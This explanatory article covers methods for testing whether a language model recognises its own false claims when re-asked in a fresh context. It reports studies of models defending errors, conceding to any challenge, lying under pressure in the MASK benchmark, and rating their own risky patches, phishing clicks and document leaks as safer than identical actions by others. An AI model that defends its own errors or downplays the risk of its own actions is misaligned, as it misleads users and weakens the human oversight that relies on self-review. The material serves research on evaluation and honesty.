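# Re-asking a language model about its own claims in a fresh context, and the self-preference that can distort the answer

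## Why a model may stand by its own error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make a false claim and then defend it when a user asks them to check. The defence alone does not show whether the model could have found the mistake. Fresh-context re-asking can help test this. A researcher opens a new conversation without the earlier exchange, shows the model its claim without saying who wrote it, and asks whether the claim is correct. Whether a model can find its own mistakes matters most when developers let it review its own work, as when a coding agent approves its own changes.

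In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and the news site Storyboard18 reported that it kept answering that the year was 2024. Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at that point, and its replies accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Once it had live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

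The current year is an awkward test, though, because a model without a clock or an internet connection has little to check its answer against. A settled historical date is a clearer example. Suppose a model says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, which is when digging began. The canal opened in 1869. When the user asks the model to check, it confirms 1859 and adds a few words about the first ships to pass through that year.

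### Inability and unwillingness

Perhaps the model cannot see the error. Nothing it learned in training separates 1859 from 1869 as the opening date, so a check brings back the answer it gave before. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a general reason to expect such gaps. They compare writing true statements with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. For a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns the patterns of a large body of text, they derive a bound that holds up to small correction terms:

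error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them if they weren't in its training text. A model that can't tell true statements of this kind from false ones will also write false ones. Later training often encourages guessing, since most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

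The bound runs in only one direction, so a model that is good at sorting true statements from false ones may still write false ones. That leaves open the other reading, in which the model would reject the claim if someone put it in neutral terms but does not do so in this conversation. "Unwillingness" is a convenient word for this, as long as it describes only a pattern of answers. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not show how often this happens, because it sorts statements by the probability the model assigns to them, and the model may give a different verdict when asked about a claim.

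*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) offers an early version of the unwillingness reading. In its leading example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is actually 9685. In a separate session, the same model answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because many answers begin with yes or no, and a coherent continuation then has to justify that word. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other people's mistakes. Models often leave a user's false statement uncorrected in ordinary conversation, although they can identify it when the task is to check facts.

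A model's admission of error is hardly better evidence than its denial, because a model that gives way to any objection would withdraw a correct date as readily as a wrong one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes chatbots that respond to a challenge by trying harder to persuade, and also the familiar reply that concedes the point at once and then makes another error.

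Which reading is right determines whether the error could be called dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to factual questions when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. If the answers conflict, the model is recorded as having "no belief". A false belief counts as inaccuracy, so a model that would answer 1859 under any neutral questioning is only inaccurate. If the model would answer 1869 to a neutral question but says 1859 here, its statement differs from its belief, which meets one of the two conditions for lying.

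A charge of dishonesty also requires an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues do not check for intent separately but build it into their scenarios, in which the model's output, such as a press statement, could plausibly mislead an audience. A user who only asks for a date to be right has not set up such a scenario, and the model's tendency to continue a text coherently would explain why it defends its error, even if it has no aim to mislead. Unwillingness is therefore necessary for a charge of dishonesty but not sufficient. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, adds a more basic limit: researchers have no working definition of a model's honesty when they have no insight into what it assesses as true.

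The remedies also differ. Live information corrected Gemini 3's error, and a reference work would do the same for a model that does not know when the canal opened. But if the model already rejects 1859 when asked in another form, more knowledge may not help, and its developers have to change the form of the question.

### Context, turns and memory

A model's reply depends on its training and its context. What it learned in training normally stays fixed while people use it. Its context is all the text that accompanies the request, including instructions, documents, search results and the conversation so far. The model cannot read any other text unless a tool adds it to the context.

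Chat systems divide a conversation into turns. The person's text goes in the user turn, and the model's text goes in the assistant turn. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models to work on alternating user and assistant turns. These labels usually show who said what.

Developers can also change which turn a sentence appears in. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude from their own programs, explains that the service keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer sends the full history each time. The earlier assistant turns in that history need not come from Claude, because developers may write them. A researcher can thus put a human-written sentence, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", in the model's turn, or put a sentence the model wrote in the user's turn. Either way, the model has no separate record of what it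 wrote, only the turn labels, any words in the prompt about authorship, and clues in the wording itself.

Prefilling means inserting text into the model's own turn. Anthropic uses the word narrowly, for text in an assistant turn that comes last in the request, so that the model continues from it. For example, a developer might write "The answer is (" and leave the model to supply the letter. Claude models later than the 4.5 generation reject requests that end this way. Researchers often use the term more broadly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for placing a finished text in an earlier assistant turn and then having the user ask for a rating. Claude's current interface still allows this because the user's turn comes last.

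A new conversation begins with an empty history, and in this sense it carries no memory of the old one. The 1859 claim, the request to check it and the defence are all absent, unless someone copies them in. For a developer who controls the whole request this is simple to arrange. Consumer apps complicate it:

- ChatGPT can draw on past chats and saved memories in a new chat, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Even a temporary chat may use them. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, and cannot change the setting afterwards.
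- Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, and a separate feature on paid plans lets it search earlier chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives a switch for each. Pausing memory stops Claude from using what it has stored.

Someone who argues with a chatbot about the Suez Canal and then clicks "new chat" may therefore unknowingly give the model a note about the argument, in which case the new chat is not a fresh context.

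### Why one answer is not enough

Even with the same context, a model may answer differently the second time. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

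If a user had challenged the first of these answers and the model had defended it, it would be odd to say that the model believed the answer was 3 July, because it had no settled answer to believe or hide. This possibility falls between inability and unwillingness, and a user cannot detect it from a single reply.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Answers still vary in practice at temperature 0, even though the system always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to server traffic. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting small differences in the sums can change which token is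 chosen. Some current models also don't allow a low temperature. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only value developers may set.

Researchers therefore ask repeatedly and count how often the model endorses the claim, meaning that it judges the claim correct when asked. The endorsement rate is the share of claims the model endorses, or the share of repeated samples in which it endorses a given claim. If a model endorses the answer 1859 in nineteen of twenty fresh contexts, its judgment is stable, whereas ten of twenty would look much more like chance.

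### Scoring, choosing and the three self-related effects

A language model acts as a judge when it scores a text or chooses between two texts, and these two tasks measure different things. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses both. In the individual format, the judge rates one text from one to five. In the pairwise format, it picks the better of two texts. It sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because position alone can sway the choice.

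A judge asked to choose between two texts must pick one, even if both contain the wrong date. Its choice can show a preference for one author, but not that it thinks either text is correct. Scoring a single text is closer to re-asking in a fresh context, but the score depends on how lenient the judge is. A judge that approves nearly everything will approve its own errors too, even if it doesn't favour its own text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) corrects for such uniform answers and calls them "attribution bias", which is unrelated to the self-attribution bias described below.

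Self-preference is a judge's habit of rating its own text higher than equally good text by others. Suppose two models each write a paragraph on the Suez Canal, and careful readers find the paragraphs equally good. If one of the models then judges both, with no names attached, and regularly gives its own the higher mark, it is showing self-preference. A strong model may also prefer its own paragraph because it is better, which is good judgment rather than self-preference.

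Self-recognition is a model's ability to identify its own text. The judge sees the same two unlabelled paragraphs, but is now asked which one it wrote instead of which is better. It shows self-recognition if it picks correctly more often than chance would allow. Panickssery and colleagues stress that self-recognition and self-preference can each exist without the other. A model might favour its own paragraph because it rates a certain sentence rhythm highly, without being able to identify the paragraph as its own. The researchers use "self" to refer to text that came from the same model, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

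A researcher can test for self-attribution bias with a single text. The researcher shows the model the sentence about 1859 in the user's turn and asks for a rating, then shows it the same sentence as the model's own earlier turn and asks again. If the model rates the sentence better as its own, the difference cannot come from style or accuracy, because neither has changed. Khullar and colleagues, who coined the term, distinguish two ways of presenting a text as the model's own. The prompt can state authorship outright with a label ("you wrote this"), or the structure of the conversation can imply it.

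Self-attribution bias could make a model defend a claim in its own turn that it would reject elsewhere. Moving the claim into a fresh context is meant to remove this bias. However, the wording stays the same, so a model that recognises its own text, or simply prefers it, may still endorse the error. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model is unable to detect the error, when it is in fact favouring its own text.

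## How to re-ask a claim in a fresh context and read the result

The simplest way to re-ask is to paste the model's whole answer into a new chat and type "Is this right?", but the reply is hard to use. Suppose the answer is a paragraph that dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859, credits Ferdinand de Lesseps with the project and describes the first ships to pass through. If the model replies "Mostly, yes", nobody can tell whether it accepts the date. A long paragraph also carries more of the model's style, which could give away its author. It works better to ask about one sentence at a time:

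1. Extract one claim that a reference work can settle. "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" will do. "The canal opened in 1859 to great celebrations" makes two claims, and a "no" could refer to either.
2. Make the claim stand alone. "It opened that year" means nothing in a new conversation, so the researcher fills in the canal and the year. If the claim rests on a document in the original conversation, the document has to come too.
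3. Remove signs of authorship. The claim goes in the user's turn, without "you said" or "an AI wrote". Rewording it can also remove traces of the model's style, but then the test no longer uses the exact sentence the model wrote.
4. Ask in neutral words, such as "Is this statement correct or incorrect?" A request to find the mistake suggests that there is one.
5. Repeat the question, each time in a new conversation, and record the endorsement rate.
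6. Look up the truth in a source other than the model, and score the verdicts against it.

For comparison, the researcher also needs to ask the same question in the same words in the original conversation. The researcher can ask it many times from the same point by leaving the earlier checks out of the history.

Neutral wording matters because the form of a question can change a model's answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models in several forms. One form offered two options ("What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the permitted answers), and another turned the first option into a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"). On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time in the two-option form and gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time in the yes/no form. All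 five models rejected the first option more often in the yes/no form. Braun reads this as a bias towards the word "no", but the English counts fit a tendency to reject the option stated in the question at least as well. When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", all five models also rejected the stated option more often than in the two-option form, even though they had to answer "yes" to reject it.

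Other models lean the opposite way, towards yes. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT correctly answered an open question about when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born (29 July 1957), but answered yes to "Was Fumio Kishida born on July 27, 1957?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leanings towards yes in some models and towards no in others. A researcher can't assume that any wording is neutral for every model, so they have to measure the leaning of the one they are using.

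Even thirty repeats leave a wide margin of error. If a model endorses a claim half the time, its rate in thirty samples will usually fall between 32% and 68%. Thirty samples are enough to distinguish a consistent answer from an even split, but too few to detect small differences between individual claims.

### Showing the claim, asking again or offering a rival

A researcher can also ask the original question again without showing the claim ("In what year did the Suez Canal open?") or show the claim beside an alternative ("Did the Suez Canal open in 1859 or 1869?").

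Asking again with an open question avoids suggesting an answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no questions for checking lists, such as a list of orchids native to Vietnam. In the final lists, 22% of the entries were correct after open questions, against 19% after yes/no questions. The difference is small, and the test had only 55 lists.

The drawback is that recalling a fact is often harder than recognising it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from 2013. The model produced the right score half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. A model that gives the same wrong score twice might therefore still reject that score when shown it. If the model instead gives a different wrong answer, such as 1863 after first saying 1859, it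 might still endorse 1859 when asked whether it is correct.

Making the model choose between two dates removes the effect of any general leaning towards yes or no. The researcher should swap the order of the dates in half the samples. However, the question now contains the right answer, which the model might not have thought of by itself. A forced choice also hides cases in which the model would accept both dates or neither. For the 2013 scores, Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT 5.4, if shown a right and a wrong score separately, would accept only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. These shares follow from the two rates above if the verdicts are independent of each other. In a forced choice, more than a quarter of the cases would therefore look like ordinary preferences, although the model had no clear view.

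Showing the model its claim is the most direct way to test whether it would still endorse it. Showing it the rival claim too, in a separate fresh context, takes twice as many requests but reveals whether the model endorses only 1859 or would endorse 1869 as well.

### Reading the four outcomes

With a verdict from each setting, a false claim can end up in any of four rows:

| In the original conversation | In a fresh context | First reading |
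|---|---|---|
| Model endorses the claim | Model rejects it | It can see the error but does not admit it in the original conversation |
| Model endorses the claim | Model endorses it | It cannot see the error |
| Model rejects the claim | Model rejects it | It made the error in passing and finds it when someone asks |
| Model rejects the claim | Model endorses it | Something in the original conversation helped it, or it gave way to the user |

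Only the top row suggests unwillingness, and that result has other possible explanations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt may change what a model takes to be true, instead of leading it to lie. A model may therefore give contradictory answers in two contexts and be honest in both. For example, if the user had earlier pasted in an article that gives the date as 1859, the model might endorse that date because of the article, then reject it in a fresh context without it. Self-attribution bias could also explain the difference.

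If a model endorses its own mistaken claim both in the original conversation and in a fresh context, it may be unable to recognize the error, or it may be favoring its own output. Comparing this with how it judges other models' claims is one way to distinguish the two explanations. If the model rejects the claim in the original conversation but endorses it in a fresh context, this often means that it backed down under challenge without finding the error.

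Single replies can also put a claim in the wrong row. If the model endorses a claim half the time in each setting, one reply from each gives the claim a one-in-four chance of landing in any given row, including the one that suggests unwillingness. Sorting claims by their endorsement rates is safer. A researcher might count 80% or more as endorsement, 20% or less as rejection, and anything in between as unsettled.

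### Why true claims need the same test

Imagine a study of 100 false claims and 100 true ones, all by the same model:

| Claims | Endorsed in the original conversation | Endorsed in a fresh context | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false | 78 | 41 | 37 |
| 100 true | 95 | 80 | 15 |

In the fresh context, the model admits 37 more errors but also endorses 15 fewer true claims, so it seems to be more sceptical of claims in general. This scepticism may account for 15 of the 37 points, which leaves 22 that are specific to false claims. Without the true claims for comparison, all 37 would seem to be specific to false claims.

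Even the 22-point figure depends on the assumption that scepticism lowers endorsement of true and false claims by the same number of percentage points. Comparing odds gives a different result. The odds of endorsing a true claim fall from 19 (95 to 5) to 4 (80 to 20), a factor of 4.75. If the odds for false claims fall by the same factor, endorsement of them drops from 78% to about 43%, close to the 41% in the example. On this reading, the model is hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones in the fresh context and has mainly become stricter.

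Repeated sampling helps to decide between these readings because it gives each claim an endorsement rate. The researcher can then calculate the AUROC for each setting, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher rate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. If the model only becomes stricter, all the rates fall but their order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the AUROC is higher in the fresh context, the model separates true claims from false ones better there.

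This only works if the true claims resemble the false ones. They should come from similar conversations, be about equally hard, and be checked with the same prompt. If the true claims were very easy, the model would accept nearly 100% of them in both settings, which would hide its scepticism.

Real checks also remove some correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, list people of a given profession who were born in a given city, and then check its list. The average number of wrong names per list fell by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

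### Where the method comes from

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study of snowballing is an early example of re-asking in a new session. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, one on each of these topics: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then invented support for the answer, such as a factorisation, a senator or a flight.

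The researchers extracted this support and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session it answered that Hale's college was Bowdoin. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its errors in this way and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures are plain averages over three tasks with very different results:

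| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

For ChatGPT on the senator task, Zhang and colleagues give 98 out of 153 as 68.6%, but it is 64.1%. If the count is right, ChatGPT's average is 66%, so the headline figure hardly changes. The differences between tasks matter more. The flight prompt repeated the list of flights, so the model could check its claim against the list. Only the senator task depends on recalled facts, as the Suez date does, and both models still endorsed between a quarter and just over a third of their false claims in that task.

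The design also has two gaps. The researchers report no results for true claims, so a model that answered "no" to every check would have scored 100%. They didn't ask for a verdict in the original conversation, and treated the claim itself as the model's position there. The results show that the models could often reject what they had written, but not whether they would have defended it if a user had asked in the original conversation.

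Later in 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues used the same idea to improve answers. In their method, Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers these questions and then revises the draft. They varied how much the model could see while answering the questions. In the joint version, the draft stays in the context. In the two-step version, the model sees only the questions, and in the factored version, it sees only one question per prompt.

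Hiding the draft from the model improved accuracy. On the lists of people by birthplace, 17% of Llama 65B's names were right without any checking, 29% with the joint version, 32% with the factored version and 36% with the two-step version. In short biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 56% to 61% with the joint version and 64% with the factored one. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, compared with 17% of the names in its lists. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because "Where was this person born?" is a different and probably easier task than naming people born in a city. The comparison between versions is better evidence because the main difference between them is what the model can see.

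A model's answers and verdicts can disagree even when nobody challenges it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". They call the question that asks for an answer the generator and the question that asks whether the answer is correct the validator. A model that judged every answer correct would agree with itself perfectly, so in some tasks they asked for both a right and a deliberately wrong answer before asking for a verdict, and in others they offered two options in random order.

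GPT-4's answers and verdicts agreed 76% of the time on average over five tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. They agreed 95% of the time for factual questions but only 62% for puzzles that required changing one number in a sum. A disagreement between the original conversation and a fresh context may therefore reflect this general inconsistency, especially in arithmetic. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the disagreement more finely by comparing how strongly a model favours each of many possible answers when writing and when judging.

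MASK, by Ren and colleagues, deliberately separates the two settings. It pressures the model to make a false statement and also asks about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes/no facts. Another model then converts each reply into a definite answer, and a program compares the answers.

Of the models with full results on MASK, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses MASK, and gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

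The "Doubling Down" scenarios in MASK are close to the Suez case, because the model is asked to confirm an earlier lie while still playing the same role. In another test, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after it made a statement and asked whether it had just lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. So a model may admit a falsehood in the same conversation if the question removes the pressure. A fresh context is one way to remove that pressure, but perhaps not the only one.

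### What later studies have found

Snowballing, in which a model builds on its own mistakes, still seems to occur in models newer than those of 2023. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, reports that the same wrong citations return in later turns. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from an outside source.

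*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor to the 2023 study. The researchers gave 2,500 problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote the fact as a standalone question, and the researchers put the question to the small model with nothing else in the context. The small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the faulty cases. It failed again much less often, and the researchers call those cases knowledge gaps.

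This supports the view that models can often give the right answer, when asked separately, to something they got wrong while writing, though 70% may be too high. The larger model's phrasing might make the question easier than the original step, and some of the correct answers could be partly luck. Without the same check on steps that were right the first time, it is hard to know how many of those answers would have changed too.

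A model's endorsement of a claim can also be misleading. Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them further on a changed answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but they endorsed either answer when a question named it. The training texts had never stated that the old answer was wrong.

The Suez dates could well behave the same way. Many texts link the canal to 1859, when digging began, so a model in a fresh context may endorse 1859 because the year is familiar, yet still answer 1869 when asked when the canal opened. In that case, the endorsement would not show that the model lacks the right answer, and asking the original question again would reveal that it can give it.

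Davidson and colleagues report that more reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong, but made Google's Gemini 3 models less biased towards saying yes. The fresh context therefore needs the same reasoning setting as the original conversation.

### How much answers change anyway

Irrelevant text in the prompt can change a model's answer, regardless of who made the claim or whether anyone defended it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question and measured how much the answers changed. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The sentence is on topic but doesn't help answer the question.

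They collected 30 answers to each question on its own and 30 with added sentences of this kind. Their score, called cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − D(answers to the plain question, answers with added sentences)

where D is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the added sentences make no difference, C3 is 1. The calculation doesn't use the right answer at all.

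Wu and colleagues then tested whether C3 could nevertheless pick out the correct answers. Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one. They compared C3 with agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement among answers to paraphrased prompts, and the confidence that the model states. The figures are averages over 16 models:

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrased prompts | Stated confidence |
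|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| FActScore (facts in biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

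C3 ranks first on all six, but it is often only slightly better than repeating the question, and on the statistics questions it is only a little better than guessing. The models' stated confidence is almost useless. Wu and colleagues also found questions on which models gave the same wrong answer with and without the added sentences, so a model consistently endorsing a claim in fresh contexts doesn't prove that the claim is true.

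Wrong answers also tend to change more than right ones, which is a bigger problem for fresh-context re-asking. Moving a claim out of its original conversation removes far more text than one sentence about artists, so some verdicts will probably change just because the surrounding text did. If verdicts on false claims are also less stable, the model could stop endorsing false claims more often than true ones, even if it was never unwilling to admit an error. This might explain part of the 22 points that remained in the invented study above after allowing for scepticism. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues measured answers to questions, not verdicts on claims.

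A researcher can check whether ordinary variation explains a change in verdicts by asking about each claim in a third setting, a fresh context that opens with a few irrelevant sentences or a short conversation on another subject. The difference between the two fresh contexts shows roughly how much verdicts vary when only irrelevant text changes. If endorsement of the false claims drops by 37 points between the original conversation and the plain fresh context, but differs by only two or three points between the two fresh contexts, ordinary variation probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

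## Judging text that stands in the model's own turn

Moving a claim out of the original conversation removes the earlier exchange, and it also moves the claim from the model's own turn to the user's. The change of turn can alter the verdict by itself. Khullar and colleagues measured this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their main tests, a model wrote a patch, which is a small change to a program meant to fix a problem, and then rated it in one of three formats:

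- In the same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model writes both in one reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch stands in an earlier assistant turn. The user then asks for a rating, which the model gives in a new turn.
- In the baseline format, the patch stands in the user's turn of a new conversation, usually without any mention of an author.

The baseline is fresh-context re-asking, except that the model scores the patch instead of judging it correct or incorrect. If the model rates the same patch more favourably in either of the other formats, it shows self-attribution bias.

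The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software projects. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. In a second coding test, the models rated the risk of patches with known security flaws and decided whether to approve them. Two other tests used text-only simulations of computer use. One had 200 situations prepared in advance, half involving phishing or scam emails. In the other, the model handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The models rated correctness and risk from 0 to 10.

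### How far the ratings shift

The ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge would put about one pair in the wrong order in a fresh context, but about eight or eleven when the patches were in its own turn. The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more than working ones; an equal increase for every patch would have left it unchanged. Khullar and colleagues link these figures to GPT-5 in one place and to Claude Sonnet 4 in another, so the figures probably describe a single judge and not an average over ten.

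The bias also affected decisions, making a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch in one setting. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because it should produce both kinds about equally often. However, Khullar and colleagues excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one, so the computer-use results cover only cases in which the model accepted the action as its own.

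Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that a long stretch of reasoning makes the task less like rating something the model has just written.

### Why it matters who wrote the text

A model's preference for its own style can't explain these gaps, because the patch is identical in both formats. A harsher baseline prompt doesn't seem to explain them either. Khullar and colleagues tried several wordings, including "judge this fairly", and the scores hardly changed. When the models rated each other's patches, the gap was much smaller and often absent, whereas a harsher prompt should have produced the same gap whichever model wrote the patch.

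The effect is largest when the text in the model's own turn really is the model's own, so the turn alone doesn't produce all of it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, and other work makes this plausible. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own output after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether eight models can tell that someone has inserted text into their earlier turns. If an inserted patch looks foreign to a model, the model may treat it as someone else's work despite the turn label. A familiar style could then still matter indirectly, by making the turn label more convincing.

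In these tests, telling the model in words who wrote the text made little difference to its scores, typically less than half a point. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that such labels do shift scores.

Because the effect depends on real authorship, a fixed test set can miss it. Suppose a company wants a model to review its own code. It collects 500 patches by people and other models, checks which ones work, and measures how well the reviewer separates working patches from failing ones. The reviewer does well even when the patches are in its own turn, as in the SWE-bench test, where the AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 in both own-turn formats. Once the reviewer is in use, it judges its own patches, and its AUROC may drop to around 0.9. If the company approves every patch rated 8 or higher, more failing patches will pass than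 the test suggested.

A researcher who re-asks factual claims can make the same mistake. For convenience, they might write "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" into the assistant turn of many models and compare the verdicts with those from a fresh context. But a model might readily reject this date as a planted sentence even if it would defend the date after producing it. The claims should therefore come from the model's own answers.

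This pattern has exceptions. In the 200 prepared computer-use situations, models rated some actions as less risky when the actions appeared in their own turn, even though they hadn't chosen them. Essays on ethical dilemmas, also written by others, gave mixed results. In Khullar and colleagues' ranking of average shifts, seven of the ten models judged the essays more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B.

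For code, moving the patch to a fresh context seems to remove most of the favouritism. In a discussion on LessWrong, Khullar and colleagues report that models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches when all the patches appeared in the user's turn.

The evidence for factual claims is less direct. In one question-answering test by Khullar and colleagues, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, chose one, and then rated all the options again, giving the chosen option a higher rating than before. For open-ended questions the bias was modest and didn't always appear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds a clearer effect in six open models, which expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's made the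 model less overconfident.

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They didn't study long agent runs with many turns, or what happens when software condenses a long transcript. They also had few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action without being pushed towards it, so it is unclear how much the bias would matter in such cases. A reader on LessWrong asked how much of the effect comes from having the text in the context twice and how much from the steps that led to it. Comparing the three formats doesn't separate these two causes.

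### The self-correction blind spot

These tests always include a request to judge the text. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* examines whether models correct an error without being asked to check. In one condition, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the researcher starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model can then continue the reply or end it. In the other condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

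Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of samples in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. The blind spot is 0 if the position of the error does not affect accuracy, and 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own output.

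Tsui tested 14 open models that don't do extended reasoning before they answer. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which he tested separately, had blind spots of 41.4% and 52.5%. He also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output and let the model continue. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models:

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output | Error in the model's output, then "Wait" |
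|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths, with planted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths, with errors from real model solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

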